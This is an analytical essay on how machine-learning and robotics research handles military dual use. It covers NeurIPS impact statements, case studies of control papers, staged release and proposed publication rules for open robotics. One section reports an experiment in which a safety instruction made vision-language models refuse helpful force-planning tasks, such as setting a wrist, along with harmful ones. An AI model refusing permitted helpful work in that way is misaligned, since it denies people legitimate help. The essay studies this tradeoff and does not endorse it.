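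$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, r)$$

Many rewards in such a set differ numerically but rank all policies in the same order. In the paper's simplest case, an agent chooses between two actions worth $r_1$ and $r_2$, each between 0 and 1. Only the difference $r_1 - r_2$ affects which action is better, so the square of possible rewards reduces to a line. The paper proves that, under a suitable convention, a designer can discard the duplicates without changing the best worst-case return. There seems to be little useful to write about weapons in an impact statement for this result.

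The paper answers the impact question "N/A", which under the guidelines means that the work has no impact on society. But the justification given is that there are many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted", so "No" would have been more accurate.

The two readings disagree about a general locomotion controller. A controller that lets a quadruped cross rubble is generic, since it helps rescuers, inspectors and soldiers. But if the researchers release it for a robot already on sale, it is only a few steps from an armed machine, because a buyer can install the software and mount a gun, as soldiers have done with Unitree's robots.

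The form of the release seems a better guide than either reading. A paper describing a training method tested only in simulation is closer to the optimiser, while tested software for a common commercial quadruped is closer to the image generator. Researchers who release such software should mention armed use. They could add that armed robot dogs already exist without their controller, but the direct-path test does not depend on whether the harm could happen without their work.

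**A trained policy for fast drone flight** has the most direct path to military use of the three. Attack drones and interceptors benefit more from fast, precise flight through tight spaces than most delivery drones do, and Scaramuzza saw the likeness in Elbit's video without a checklist to prompt him. Researchers who publish such a policy should therefore point out its military use.

Pointing out a possible military use does not mean that the policy would contribute much to a weapon. Swift's policy, for example, was fitted to one hall, and an author could say so in the next sentence of the impact statement.

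| Work | Few steps from a weapon? | More useful to weapons than to most other machines? | Should authors point it out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust-RL theorem | No | No | No |
| Locomotion method tested in simulation | No | No | Probably not |
| Locomotion software for a robot on sale | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trained policy for fast drone flight | Yes, on the same type of drone | Probably | Yes |

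The word "negative" is as unclear as "direct". The guidelines do not specify whether military use counts as a negative application, so a researcher who regards an interceptor over Kyiv as a good use of drone control might sincerely answer that the paper leads to none. The checklist's examples of misuse are disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance, with no mention of robots or other machines that move.

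The test also works poorly on research whose effects accumulate across papers. The six papers in the earlier example together sped up a drone's development by two months, but each could pass as a small, generic improvement with no direct path to any application.

### NeurIPS's rules in 2026

NeurIPS still requires the checklist and rejects papers without it before review. Authors must now also include it in the final version of an accepted paper, which was optional in 2021, so that readers can see the answers.

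On weapons, the conference's code of ethics goes further than the checklist. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to consider whether people could foreseeably use their technology to injure or kill, directly or through misuse. It refuses research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems".

That ban would cover very little control research. A gust controller's primary goal is to keep a drone steady, whoever buys it. Even a paper on terminal guidance could probably be accepted if its authors presented the problem as following a moving object after losing the radio link. The ban may deter people who openly work on weapons, but whether it applies depends heavily on how authors describe their aims.

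Two other rules could be more useful. Researchers who release models with a high risk of misuse or dual use should include safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct before they get access. That could apply to flight software for common drones, though an armed group would readily accept the code to get the software. Researchers whose papers are accepted must also disclose who funded the work, including government grants from the previous 36 months. Readers can then see whether DARPA funded a drone paper without having to interview its authors, as Swissinfo did with Scaramuzza.

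Ethics reviewers comment on papers but still cannot reject them. In extreme cases, the programme chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality.

### ICML, ICLR and the robotics conferences

ICML (2024), another large machine-learning conference, based its paper guidelines on the NeurIPS checklist. ICML has also kept a separate impact statement in recent years, but its paper template offers a stock sentence for authors who think their work has only the usual consequences of progress in machine learning. The 2026 reward-shaping paper contains nearly the same sentence. Authors can write their own statement instead.

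The stock sentence mentions consequences without naming any. If every paper with nothing to report uses it, though, a reader can skip it and notice the papers with a different statement. In 2020, a reader had to get through seven sentences to find out whether they contained anything. The advantage disappears if drone papers use the stock sentence too, and its wording doesn't prevent that.

ICLR, the third of the large machine-learning conferences, has a code of ethics and in recent years has invited authors to add an optional ethics statement.

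Many papers on walking and flying robots appear instead at the robotics conferences CoRL, RSS and ICRA, which have traditionally required less. CoRL has required a section on limitations, but these are usually technical weaknesses, such as a controller that fails on ice. As of 2025, none of the three appeared to have a general requirement like the NeurIPS question about harm to society. A theorist may therefore have to answer a question about misuse when submitting to NeurIPS, even though a team with a working drone does not have to answer one at ICRA.

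### Weak incentives, little guidance and trivial answers

Ashurst and colleagues found that authors in 2020 had little reason to take the statement seriously, since NeurIPS set no standard of quality. In a survey they cite, the vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on it, and just under half spent less than one. Prunkl and colleagues add that researchers are used to promoting their work, and that companies may not want their employees to describe risks that threaten the business. They suggest awarding prizes for good statements and giving statements more weight in peer review.

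NeurIPS responded by telling reviewers to reward honesty about harms, but a cautious author who sees only the acceptance rates may still decide not to mention weapons. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that NeurIPS accepted 16% of the papers that reviewers flagged for ethical problems, compared with 25.6% of all papers. This does not show that a flag hurts a paper's chances, because some reviewers flagged papers simply for presenting their results poorly, and weak papers would have done badly anyway.

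The complaint about lack of guidance was also reasonable. Prunkl and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a British research funder asked nanoscientists to list the risks of their projects. Most listed fairly minor ones such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. Some said afterwards they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who did better had brought in specialists from other fields.

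Prunkl and colleagues warn that authors will respond to overly prescriptive instructions with boilerplate, and the stock sentence suggests they were right. The deepfake examples are a reasonable compromise because they show authors where to draw the line without giving them wording to copy. A similar pair for robotics, perhaps flight software for a common drone and a convergence proof, would help control researchers more than another list of principles.

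Another worry is that a short statement trivialises the subject. Readers may think that an engineer can predict in one paragraph how a method will be used, or that a method is safe because its authors mentioned no danger. Prunkl and colleagues take this worry seriously, but they also think that researchers are well placed to anticipate likely applications and technical limits. This is especially true of robot control, because the people who built a controller know which machines it runs on, whether it needs motion capture and how long it would take to move it to another drone. Even if they know nothing about arms races, two sentences on those points would be more informative than a page about the method's effects on society.

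In 2021, ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions for ethics review. To test consistency, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. The ethics reviewers had relevant expertise, but they also found the judgements difficult. When two of them read the same flagged paper, they disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it raised any ethical issue.

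The organisers also ran keyword searches for withdrawn datasets, surveillance, and the generation of faces or voices, to catch papers that reviewers had missed. These searches would not have found a paper on flying in gusts. NeurIPS accepted eight main-track papers on ethical conditions and rejected one. Those numbers are consistent with the organisers' intention to educate authors rather than police them.

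### Whether the statements changed any research

Most authors stopped writing impact statements once they became optional. David Liu and colleagues, who studied the statements, ran an automated search of the papers accepted in 2021 and found discussions of social impact in 768 of them, or 32.9%. The year before, about 90% of papers had included a real attempt at a statement. The team read 12 of the papers in which the search had found no statement and confirmed that none had one, but a sample that small cannot rule out that about 20% of such papers did. Even then, fewer than half of the 2021 papers would have had a statement, so search errors would not explain the drop.

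The team then read 231 of the statements closely. The percentages below overlap, because one statement could do several of these things.

| What authors wrote or did | Share of 231 statements |
| --- | --- |
| Discussed positive impacts, though NeurIPS had asked about negative ones | 36% |
| Warned about malicious users | 14% |
| Proposed a way to reduce a harm | 11% |
| Put such a measure into practice | 2.2% |

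The five papers in the last row come closest to showing a change in research. In one of them, the harm was the energy needed to train large models, and the remedy was an algorithm that needed less computing. Researchers already had plenty of reasons apart from the environment to want such an algorithm, so this paper is weak evidence that being asked about harms changed what they did.

Some authors argued that any harm came from their whole subfield and that their paper added nothing new to it. Ethics reviewers sometimes used the same reasoning to argue against rejecting a paper. This is the "one paper among many" argument, and Shevlane and Dafoe's reply applies here too.

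The ethics reviews had a clearer effect, though mostly on the text. David Liu and colleagues examined 96 reviews of 50 papers. Two-thirds of the reviews recommended adding something, such as a discussion of misuse, and only six recommended removing anything. Authors who replied were always willing to accept at least some of the suggestions. But nearly all of these papers had been accepted, since the reviews of 215 rejected papers were not public. Bengio and colleagues also report that authors replied to only 31% of all ethics reviews.

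None of this shows whether the requirement affected what researchers chose to work on next. Some authors in the 2020 survey valued thinking about impacts more than the statement itself, and that benefit might appear only in a later project, for instance if a laboratory decided to keep its flight software private. To measure it, someone would have to follow research groups for several years and compare those that had to write statements with similar groups that did not. Robotics would be a good field for this, because some robot-control groups publish mainly at NeurIPS and others at ICRA. The comparison would still be imperfect, since the groups that publish at ICRA are also more likely to have a real drone.

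## What robot-control papers say about weapons and surveillance

Control researchers write about the possible harms of their work in very different ways. Some name autonomous weapons, while others say in one sentence that they have nothing to highlight. Eight papers from 2019 to 2026 show this range, including *PACE*, the paper on robot arms, and the 2026 paper on reward shaping. The papers were picked by hand, most of them because they mention misuse, so they cannot show how common each kind of answer is.

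### From balancing a pole to autonomous weapons

van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, found a way to stop a learning program from having to learn the same lesson twice. A standard exercise in control is to move a cart so that a pole on top of it stays upright. A pole falling to the right needs the mirror image of the response to a pole falling to the left. If $s$ is the state of the cart and pole, and $L[s]$ is its mirror image, a sensible policy satisfies

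$$\pi(\text{push left} \mid s) = \pi(\text{push right} \mid L[s])$$

The new networks have this equation built in, so practice on one side also improves the policy on the other. They learned faster than ordinary networks when balancing the pole, catching prey in a small grid world and playing the video game Pong.

Van der Pol and colleagues expected no immediate risk from the algorithm. But they pointed out that it speeds up work on Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical description of step-by-step decisions, which also covers self-driving cars and power grids. They named autonomous weapons as an application that would pose a risk to society, and warned that learned control strategies are hard to verify and could cause accidents. The method is so general that the 2020 guidance would probably have let them write "not applicable" instead of discussing these risks.

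Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with two levels of policy. A "manager" sets a goal, such as a point to walk to, and a "worker" moves the joints to reach it. Early in training, the manager cannot tell whether a goal was a bad idea or the worker was simply unable to reach it. The remedy was to add a share of the worker's expected return, $\eta_w$, to the manager's own, $\eta_m$:

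$$\eta_m' = \eta_m + \lambda\, \eta_w$$

When $\lambda$ is zero, the worker's difficulties have no effect on the manager. Values between 0.005 and 0.02 were enough to help. In a task where a four-legged robot collects apples and avoids bombs, the best average return rose from 3.04 to 4.10.

In a broader impacts section added to a later version of the paper, Kreidieh and colleagues write that they want robots to serve society but that "the methods could be used in weapons". They support strong regulation of such methods "when used in the world", but don't describe a particular rule. Rules about training methods would be hard to enforce, because an inspector examining a robot could not easily tell whether its manager had received a share of its worker's return. Limits on what a weapon may do without a person's approval would apply however engineers had trained the weapon.

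### Diffusion policies and a landing drone

*Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (Thilges, Celik and colleagues, 2026) contains the most explicit of the eight statements. Many learned policies represent the next action as a bell curve around a single best guess. This works badly when there are two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, because averaging them leads to a collision. A diffusion policy can represent both options. It starts from a fixed point and reaches an action through a series of small, partly random steps.

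One established way to train such a policy traces the effect of every change back through all the steps, which takes a lot of time and memory. Thilges and colleagues instead train each step to point in the direction that a second network predicts will increase the return. With 128 steps, this cut one round of network training for a simulated G1, a humanoid that Unitree sells, from 82 seconds to 1.1.

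One robot-control paper calls the ability to train complex control policies efficiently "a dual-use technology" and says that people might build such policies into autonomous weapons, drones or surveillance systems without adequate human oversight. It also mentions job losses and encourages researchers to keep developing frameworks for safety and ethical deployment.

A weapons maker probably has greater needs than shorter training time, because bell-curve policies still train slightly faster and walking and flying policies take little compute to train. The new method's clearest advantage was on HumanoidBench, a set of simulated whole-body tasks for humanoids, some of which involve handling objects. Chinese military researchers are working on manipulation for humanoids, so an armed humanoid seems a more plausible result of this research than a better drone, although the statement mentions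 drones but not humanoids.

In a master's thesis at Imperial College London, *Vision-Based Autonomous Drone Control using Supervised Learning in Simulation*, Christl (2020) trained a network to steer a small drone to a marked landing platform using the drone's camera and basic sensors. A path-planning program with access to the layout of the simulated room computed the best command from each position. The network then learned to choose the same command without the layout.

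The thesis has an ethics section, although no conference required one. Christl acknowledges "a potential for military use" and replies that the system is "passive and non-aggressive" and has the explicit objective of causing no harm. That describes Christl's intention, but the network steers a drone towards whatever it was trained to approach, regardless of the user's purpose. A better reason not to worry is that Christl designed the system around the DJI Tello, a toy-sized drone, and the pandemic prevented him from testing the trained network outside the simulator.

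### Robust agents with "harmful purposes"

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) is about making a policy robust by training it against an attacker that disturbs it, for example by corrupting its sensor readings. The policy learns little if the attacker is too weak, or so strong that the task becomes impossible. The right strength also changes from moment to moment, because a robot crossing a narrow bridge can tolerate much less disturbance than one on open ground.

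The solution was to let the attacker use only disturbances that leave enough of the return within reach:

$$Q_{\text{attack}} \;\ge\; Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,\big(Q_{\text{normal}} - Q_{\text{worst}}\big)$$

Each $Q$ is the highest return that a policy could expect from the present moment under the chosen attack, the worst attack allowed or no attack. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap between the worst-attack and no-attack returns that the attacker must preserve. If the return is 100 with no attack and 20 under the worst attack, and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the attacker must leave a return of at least $20 + 0.6 \times 80 = 68$ achievable.

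Schott and colleagues tested an approximate version of this on a simulated two-legged runner with corrupted sensor readings. Training with $\alpha = 0.6$ gave better results than training against attacks of random strength. Policies trained against one fixed strength did well at that strength but poorly at others.

The paper's impact statement calls the immediate effect on society "primarily positive", because robust agents fail catastrophically less often. It also lists the risk of "misuse in settings where robust agents are deployed for harmful purposes". This is the brake argument, but the statement gives no example of a harmful purpose or a machine.

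They also warn that somebody could use their attacks to disturb a robot that still perceives normal conditions. Doing this to a hostile drone would be a defence. But the attack in the main experiments needs a copy of the target's networks to calculate how they respond to each change in the input, and people under attack from a drone seldom have one.

One of the paper's four authors works at Safran Electronics and Defense, a French company that makes military equipment. This does not show that the research had a military purpose, and the acknowledgements list a French government programme as a supporter. Still, someone at such a company could presumably say more than most academics about where a robust controller might be used, and the impact statement includes none of that. The reason could be that companies may not want their employees to describe risks to the business, as Prunkl and colleagues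 suggested. It could also be that impact statements are short and nobody expected more.

### A drone camera for disaster response

The fullest discussion of surveillance is in a paper about perception, *ADAPT* (2022). Davila, VanPelt and colleagues designed a camera unit that a drone can carry and that analyses its own images in flight. Its parts cost less than $7,700. They intended it as a general-purpose tool for disaster response, and their example was monitoring frozen rivers in Alaska, where ice breaking up in spring can cause sudden floods.

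The unit tracks its position and the camera's direction so the software can place whatever it detects on a map. This requires precise timing. If a drone is turning at 10 degrees a second and looking at ground 200 metres away, a one-second error in the image's time stamp misplaces the detected object by about 35 metres.

In their ethical statement, Davila and colleagues write that people could use drones with AI to poach endangered animals, hinder the police, "carry out acts of violence", or collect data on marginalised groups to exploit or disenfranchise them. They say that anyone who makes this technology more accessible has a duty to advocate rules that protect the people most vulnerable to abuse. They also published all the hardware plans and software, because they wanted small organisations to be able to build their own copies.

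The unit could easily be adapted for surveillance. Users are meant to swap in different neural networks, and with one that detects people, the unit would map people instead of ice. The paper's introduction cites a "drone surveillance system" for identifying violent individuals as one of several examples of useful aerial imaging. The paper therefore treats watching people from the air as a benefit on its first page but as a danger on its seventh, where the watchers and their purpose are different.

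How the unit could be used for violence is less obvious. It weighs 2.6 kilograms and costs more than twenty times as much as one of Wild Hornets' attack drones, so an operator would not want to lose it in an explosion. It would suit reconnaissance better. Davila and colleagues list violence and surveillance together, although their design would be much easier to use for surveillance.

### Similar methods, different answers

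The reward-shaping paper and *MDP Homomorphic Networks* both make a problem smaller without changing its best solution. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* treats mirror-image situations as one, and the reward-shaping paper treats rewards as one if they rank every policy in the same order. Neither method is more useful for weapons than for warehouses, yet one group of researchers mentioned autonomous weapons and the other wrote that it had no consequences to highlight.

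The difference comes mainly from how the authors read the question. In 2020, NeurIPS asked about consequences in general, so a conscientious author could trace a long path from balancing a pole to building a weapon. NeurIPS now asks whether there is a direct path to harm, which excuses generic methods, so each answer was reasonable under the rule in force when it was written.

The rule has an exception. Thilges and colleagues also presented a general method in 2026, but they named weapons. They write that "any general-purpose advancement in autonomous control" has potential negative effects. By that reasoning, the reward-shaping paper should have mentioned some, and *PACE* should have discussed them in the paper itself, not only in one sentence of the checklist.

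*PACE* is in one sense closer to a working machine, because it used real robot arms, while Thilges and colleagues tested their policies only in simulation. But a robot arm on a laboratory bench is an unlikely weapon, whereas a training method that works well on humanoids could matter to an army. This difference in the work explains some of the difference between the two answers, though probably not all of it.

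The two 2026 papers on robust learning are a closer match. Schott and colleagues prepare a policy for disturbances, and the reward-shaping paper prepares one for mistakes in the reward. Both optimise for a bad case within a set of possibilities. Schott and colleagues ran experiments and plan to release code, which gives them slightly more reason to mention misuse. But their work on a simulated runner is hardly more dangerous than a theorem, so the most likely explanation for the difference is that only one group felt obliged to name a risk.

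Whether a paper mentions weapons is therefore a poor guide to its risk. A search of the eight papers for the word "weapons" would find the pole-balancing method but miss *ADAPT*, which comes with a parts list and assembly plans.

### What the authors add to the warning

A statement that names a harm is more useful if it also explains how the harm might come about, how likely it is and what the authors propose to do about it.

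| Paper | Harm | How it might come about | Likelihood | What the authors want |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| van der Pol and colleagues | Autonomous weapons, accidents, job losses | Faster solutions to a very general kind of problem | No immediate risk | Precautions against accidents |
| Kreidieh and colleagues | Weapons | Not explained | Not given | Strong regulation |
| Thilges and colleagues | Autonomous weapons, drones, surveillance, job losses | Use of trained policies without adequate oversight | Not given | Frameworks for safety and deployment |
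| Christl | Military use | Autonomous flight in general | Not given | Nothing further |
| Schott and colleagues | "Harmful purposes", deception | Explained only for deception | Mostly positive effects | Responsible use |
| Davila and colleagues | Violence, poaching, exploitation of marginalised groups | Easier access to drones with AI | Not given | Rules that protect vulnerable people |

None of the six papers explains how its work could lead to weapons or surveillance in enough detail for a reader to check. Van der Pol and colleagues come closest to estimating a likelihood, with a single sentence about immediate risk. The requests for regulation seem sincere, but they do not specify which machines or uses the rules should cover, so a legislator could not act on them.

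None of the researchers mentions changing a decision about release, either. Van der Pol, Kreidieh, Davila and their colleagues published their code, and Schott and colleagues promise to do so once a conference or journal accepts their paper. Code that plays Pong is harmless enough to publish without explanation. Davila and colleagues may well be right to publish plans for a drone camera that could be used for surveillance, given the damage floods do to Alaskan villages, but they could have explained why they thought the benefits outweighed the risks. For example, they might have said that a government or a rich company can already buy something similar, while a village council cannot.

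A specific reason would also help when a paper truthfully says that its work has no direct path to harm. Wang and colleagues could give one for their robust-RL theorems, which assume that a learner can sample the next state for every combination of state and action. It takes 12 numbers to describe the motion of a rigid drone, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. If each number could take only ten values, there would be $10^{12}$ states. With ten possible actions and a thousand samples of each combination, a computer that drew a million samples a second would need more than 300 years.

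Nobody is going to fly a drone with the methods the theorems cover. Practical methods use neural networks to generalise between states, which the theorems leave out. Two sentences explaining this would be easy to check, and easy to correct if someone later extended the theory to neural networks.

### When a safeguard also blocks help

*On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (Xie, Rice and Correll, May 2025) makes dual use the subject of an experiment rather than a remark at the end of a paper. Helping people physically sometimes takes force. A nurse who sets a dislocated wrist and an attacker who breaks one may push in much the same way, so a robot that refuses to break a wrist may also refuse to set one. Xie and colleagues measured how often this happens.

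In one study, researchers tested three commercial vision-language models, which take in images and text and can plan a robot's movements. They gave the models pictures of a person and asked for the force and torque that a robot should apply. Three of the tasks were helpful, namely setting a dislocated wrist, massaging a neck and making a surgical incision. The other three were violent acts on the same parts of the body. The researchers made each request with and without an added safety instruction based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. This test used 1,800 queries. A second test used 360 queries about how hard a robot should grip.

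| Test | Harmful plans without the safeguard | With it | Helpful plans without the safeguard | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Force and torque | 53% | 19% | 50% | 39% |
| Grip | 67% | 1.7% | 91% | 45% |

(The text of the paper also gives 38% for helpful plans in the first test, but the figures for the three tasks average 38.7%.)

In the first test, the safeguard removed about two-thirds of the harmful plans and a fifth of the helpful ones. In the second, it removed nearly all of the harmful plans but also half of the helpful ones. Both tests evaluated plans on a screen, and no robot carried them out.

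These figures also measure how often the models produced a forceful plan, not how good the plan was. In the first test, Xie and colleagues counted a response as helpful if the planned force was above a fixed threshold, so a plan to cut a patient in the wrong place could still count. The incision task accounts for the largest part of the loss, with forceful plans falling from 49% to 30%, but many people would be glad if a general-purpose model declined to operate on someone's stomach. Without that task, the average falls only from 50% to 43%, and the rate for massage did not fall at all.

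The size of the loss also varied a great deal between models. In the grip test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no helpful plans with the safeguard in place, although it had never given a harmful one without it. GPT-4.1 Mini went from complying with every harmful request to complying with at most 5% of them, and still gave every helpful grip. The trade-off therefore depends on the particular model and was tested with only one short instruction, and at least one model largely avoided it on these tasks. All three models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well be better at telling harmful requests from helpful ones.

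Xie and colleagues reject the conclusion that robots should develop without safeguards. They ask researchers to find methods that prevent harm without hindering that development, and cite the night-time care of elderly people as a reason to do so. They also argue that robots that learn from touch must sometimes be free to "exceed their safety thresholds", as people do when they learn a physical skill. The experiment gives little support for that argument, because it tested whether models would comply with a request, and no robot in it learned anything.

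Their safeguard works only because the model receives requests in words. "Massage the neck" and "strangle the neck" are different sentences, even if the forces overlap. The lower-level program that moves the motors receives only numbers. For example, a controller that corrects a drone's flight in gusts receives a desired velocity and some sensor readings, which look the same whether the drone is carrying blood or a grenade. Asimov's instructions can't be added to this controller because it doesn't process language.

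A manufacturer could put such a check in the layer above, where a robot interprets what its owner wants. That would suit a care robot that runs the manufacturer's own software and takes spoken orders, but it would have little effect on an open-source flight controller, because users can connect it to any planner or fly the drone by hand.

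## Proposed publication rules for open robotics

Van der Pol, Kreidieh and their colleagues named weapons as a possible use of their methods and published the code anyway. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Vincent Boulanin, who leads research on autonomous weapons at SIPRI, want roboticists to think harder about what they release, to whom and in what form. Their paper appeared in the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's magazine in December 2025, and a free version followed in January 2026. They ask for "a fundamental cultural shift in research practices" more than for new regulation.

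### Why openness raises the risk

Few groups other than states have the resources to make a nuclear or biological weapon, even if they can read the research. Righetti and Boulanin argue that, by contrast, "any motivated individual or group" can build a mobile weapon from open designs, free software and off-the-shelf parts. Open release removes much of the work that would otherwise hold them back. In a shorter article for IEEE Spectrum, they conclude that misuse of open robotics is probably more likely to cause harm than misuse of nuclear or biological research.

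That claim about likelihood may well be right, but one engineered pandemic could kill far more people than a great many small drones. It doesn't follow that robotics needs rules as strict as biology's, and Righetti and Boulanin don't ask for them. They think closing research indiscriminately would do great damage, and they describe openness as a continuum between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

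Openness also exposes robots to sabotage. Righetti and Boulanin cite an attempt by unknown people to plant a backdoor in XZ Utils, a program distributed with Linux, and report that most users of the robot toolkit ROS admit to neglecting cybersecurity. Keeping code secret is a doubtful remedy, because outsiders can find flaws in open code. *Why I Believe Open Robotics*, a personal essay, argues more broadly that open development lets researchers audit the systems and journalists investigate them.

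### What makes one release riskier than another

Righetti and Boulanin estimate how likely misuse is by weighing several factors that affect how much money, skill and effort someone would need to obtain the work, adapt it and do harm with it.

| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Surgical robots | Swarms |
| Maturity | Theoretical paper | Mature software package |
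| Form of release | Compiled library with few functions, or a paper behind a paywall | Open code repository |
| Skill needed | Untested, undocumented code | Tested code with a manual |

Under the proposed rules, the severity of the harm depends on who or what would suffer, how widely and how often, and whether the misuse would cause the harm directly or through later events.

The paywall is probably the weakest of these barriers, since roboticists routinely post free copies of their papers. Documentation matters more, but a good manual helps armed groups as well as rescue teams, so a badly documented release scores as safer. Writing a worse manual would be a poor response, because rescue teams would crash more drones while an army's engineers would read the code instead. A laboratory worried about a well-documented controller would do better to limit who receives it.

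### The risk matrix on two releases

As an example of how to combine the two judgements, Righetti and Boulanin print a matrix with three levels of likelihood and three of severity, scored from 1 to 3. The risk score is

$$\text{risk} = \text{likelihood} \times \text{severity}$$

A score of 1–3 is low and may need no action. A score of 4–6 is medium and requires measures to reduce the risk. A score of 6–9 is high and requires researchers to reduce the risk drastically or avoid it, which can mean not publishing.

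Suppose a reviewer is scoring a theoretical paper on robust reinforcement learning and a documented flight controller for common outdoor drones, released with trained weights. The reviewer might give the theory a severity of 2, assuming it could one day make some armed drone a little better, and the controller a 3, because it could help many people build weapons. The scores then depend on the guess about likelihood.

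| Release | Severity | Score if likelihood is low | If medium | If high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theoretical paper | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Flight controller with weights | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The most natural guesses are probably low for the theory and medium for the controller, which give scores of 2 and 6. But the printed bands overlap at 6, so the controller's risk is both medium and high. The matrix labels the cells that score 6 "High" and those that score 3 "Medium", although the printed bands put 3 in low. Four of the nine cells therefore have an uncertain rating. This looks like a slip, and bands of 1–2, 3–4 and 6–9 would match every label in the matrix.

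Even with the bands repaired, a change of one level in the likelihood can change what a laboratory should do. Two reviewers who agree on all the facts could still choose different levels, because the matrix does not define the event whose likelihood they are estimating. One might ask whether anybody will ever put this controller in a weapon. That is quite likely for any popular flight software, given what happened to Betaflight, so the score is 9. The other might ask whether the release will give somebody a weapon they could not have built with the autopilots already available. That is unlikely, so the score is 3.

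The second question, about how much difference the release itself would make, seems better for deciding whether to publish. Reviewers could at least write down the event they have in mind, such as an armed group using the code within three years to do something existing autopilots can't. They should also note which parts of the release carry the risk, which are usually the tested code and the manual more than the trained weights.

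Multiplying the levels is also a problem because the numbers only rank the possibilities. Suppose that low, medium and high likelihood mean 1%, 10% and 50%, and that the three severities mean 1, 10 and 1,000 people hurt. The matrix gives a score of 3 both to a release with low likelihood and high severity and to one with high likelihood and low severity, but the first would hurt $0.01 \times 1000 = 10$ people on average and the second $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$.

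Righetti and Boulanin say that weighing risks against benefits in the matrix is partly subjective. They recommend that people with different interests, including those whom misuse might harm, discuss the rating and publish their reasons. A matrix is useful for that discussion if it makes reviewers explain their guesses, but it would be a bad way to decide automatically which papers to reject.

### The four proposals

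The roadmap starts with education. Righetti and Boulanin report that most technical universities have no dedicated classes on responsible research, and that students tend to see separate ethics classes as unrelated to engineering. They would put dual-use risk and cybersecurity into core robotics courses, for instance when a class discusses designing a robot for a particular job. Teachers would need training too, which conference workshops could provide. Universities can make these changes without waiting for a national or international agreement. The changes might not affect what anyone publishes, but such teaching could have helped the nanoscientists who felt unprepared when a funder asked them about risks.

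The next proposal is to reward risk assessment. Funders could make an assessment a condition of a grant. Professional societies could supply checklists and help laboratories set up review boards. Journals and conferences could have reviewers examine a serious risk assessment as a contribution in its own right, and require one in papers on high-risk applications. Supervisors could ask their students about misuse. Funders, unlike NeurIPS, would ask about risks before the work starts, when a team can still choose a different design or plan to keep some code private. Applicants have a reason to play down risks if they fear losing the grant, so funders would have to make clear that an honest answer won't count against them.

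Moderation of high-risk material is the most demanding proposal. Conferences, journals and preprint servers would screen work before publishing it, and some code repositories would have a gate, where users prove who they are and state what they want the code for. Robotics societies would sort research into four levels, on the model of the biosafety levels used in the life sciences:

- low-risk work would need no screening or gating
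- medium-risk work would need some
- high-risk work might need additional safeguards
- unacceptable applications would have no access to mainstream venues.

Righetti and Boulanin point out that companies that synthesise genes already check their customers' identities and purposes. But these companies control a physical product that customers have to come back for, whereas an approved user of a code repository can copy everything once and post it elsewhere. If each user has a 1% chance of leaking the code, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 20 users ($1 - 0.99^{20}$) and over 99% with 500. Gated access therefore suits code that a few research partners need better than code meant for the whole field. It can also fail quickly. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the developer first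 offered access to a hosted version.

The moderation plan also includes a register of real cases of dual use and misuse, perhaps kept by the robotics society's committee on responsible research. It may be the most useful item in the roadmap, since it would replace some guesses about likelihood with evidence. The register would be biased against open projects, though, because investigators can recognise well-known open code more easily than a weapons maker's encrypted software.

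The last proposal is for roboticists to define red lines, uses of robots that the field considers off limits. Righetti and Boulanin think the 2022 open letter on arming general-purpose robots was too narrow, but they expect agreement on anything broader to be difficult and gradual. In the meantime, researchers could release code under licences that forbid certain uses. They could revoke access, refuse updates or sue anyone who breaks the terms.

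Such a licence might deter a company with money and a reputation to lose, but it would hardly deter an armed group. It also conflicts with the licences of some software that laboratories build on. ArduPilot and Betaflight both use the GNU General Public License, which does not let people who redistribute the software add their own restrictions. A laboratory that builds its controller into either program therefore cannot distribute the result with a ban on weapons use. PX4's licence would allow such a ban, but anybody could still use the original PX4 for weapons.

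### Screening papers, as biology does

The biology and health preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv screen submissions for material that poses a biosecurity or health risk. In robotics, most papers that might raise concern go through a single server, arXiv, so a similar check would be easy to add there. But it would cover only papers, and much of the risk comes from code on GitHub and similar sites.

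A screener also needs to know what to look for. In biology, US biosecurity advisers listed seven kinds of worrying experiment in 2007. Grinbaum and Adomaitis, who adapt the list to language models, say it includes work that makes a pathogen more harmful, helps it resist treatment or escape detection, or makes it more stable or easier to spread. A robotics version might name work that helps a drone resist jamming, escape detection or stay stable in gusts. Nearly every paper on robust control would then need screening, so the list would also need a condition about how close the work is to a usable machine.

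Biology's stricter measures did not delay papers for long, either. In 2012, researchers described how they had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. Restrictions on publication lasted a few months, until the article was revised, whereas a freeze on US federal funding lasted until 2017. Funders seem to have had more lasting influence than publishers. They would have less influence over research on small drones, because a laboratory can do it with cheap equipment.

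### Releasing in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2

OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. The smallest had 124 million parameters, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), and the largest had 1.5 billion. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the pauses between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

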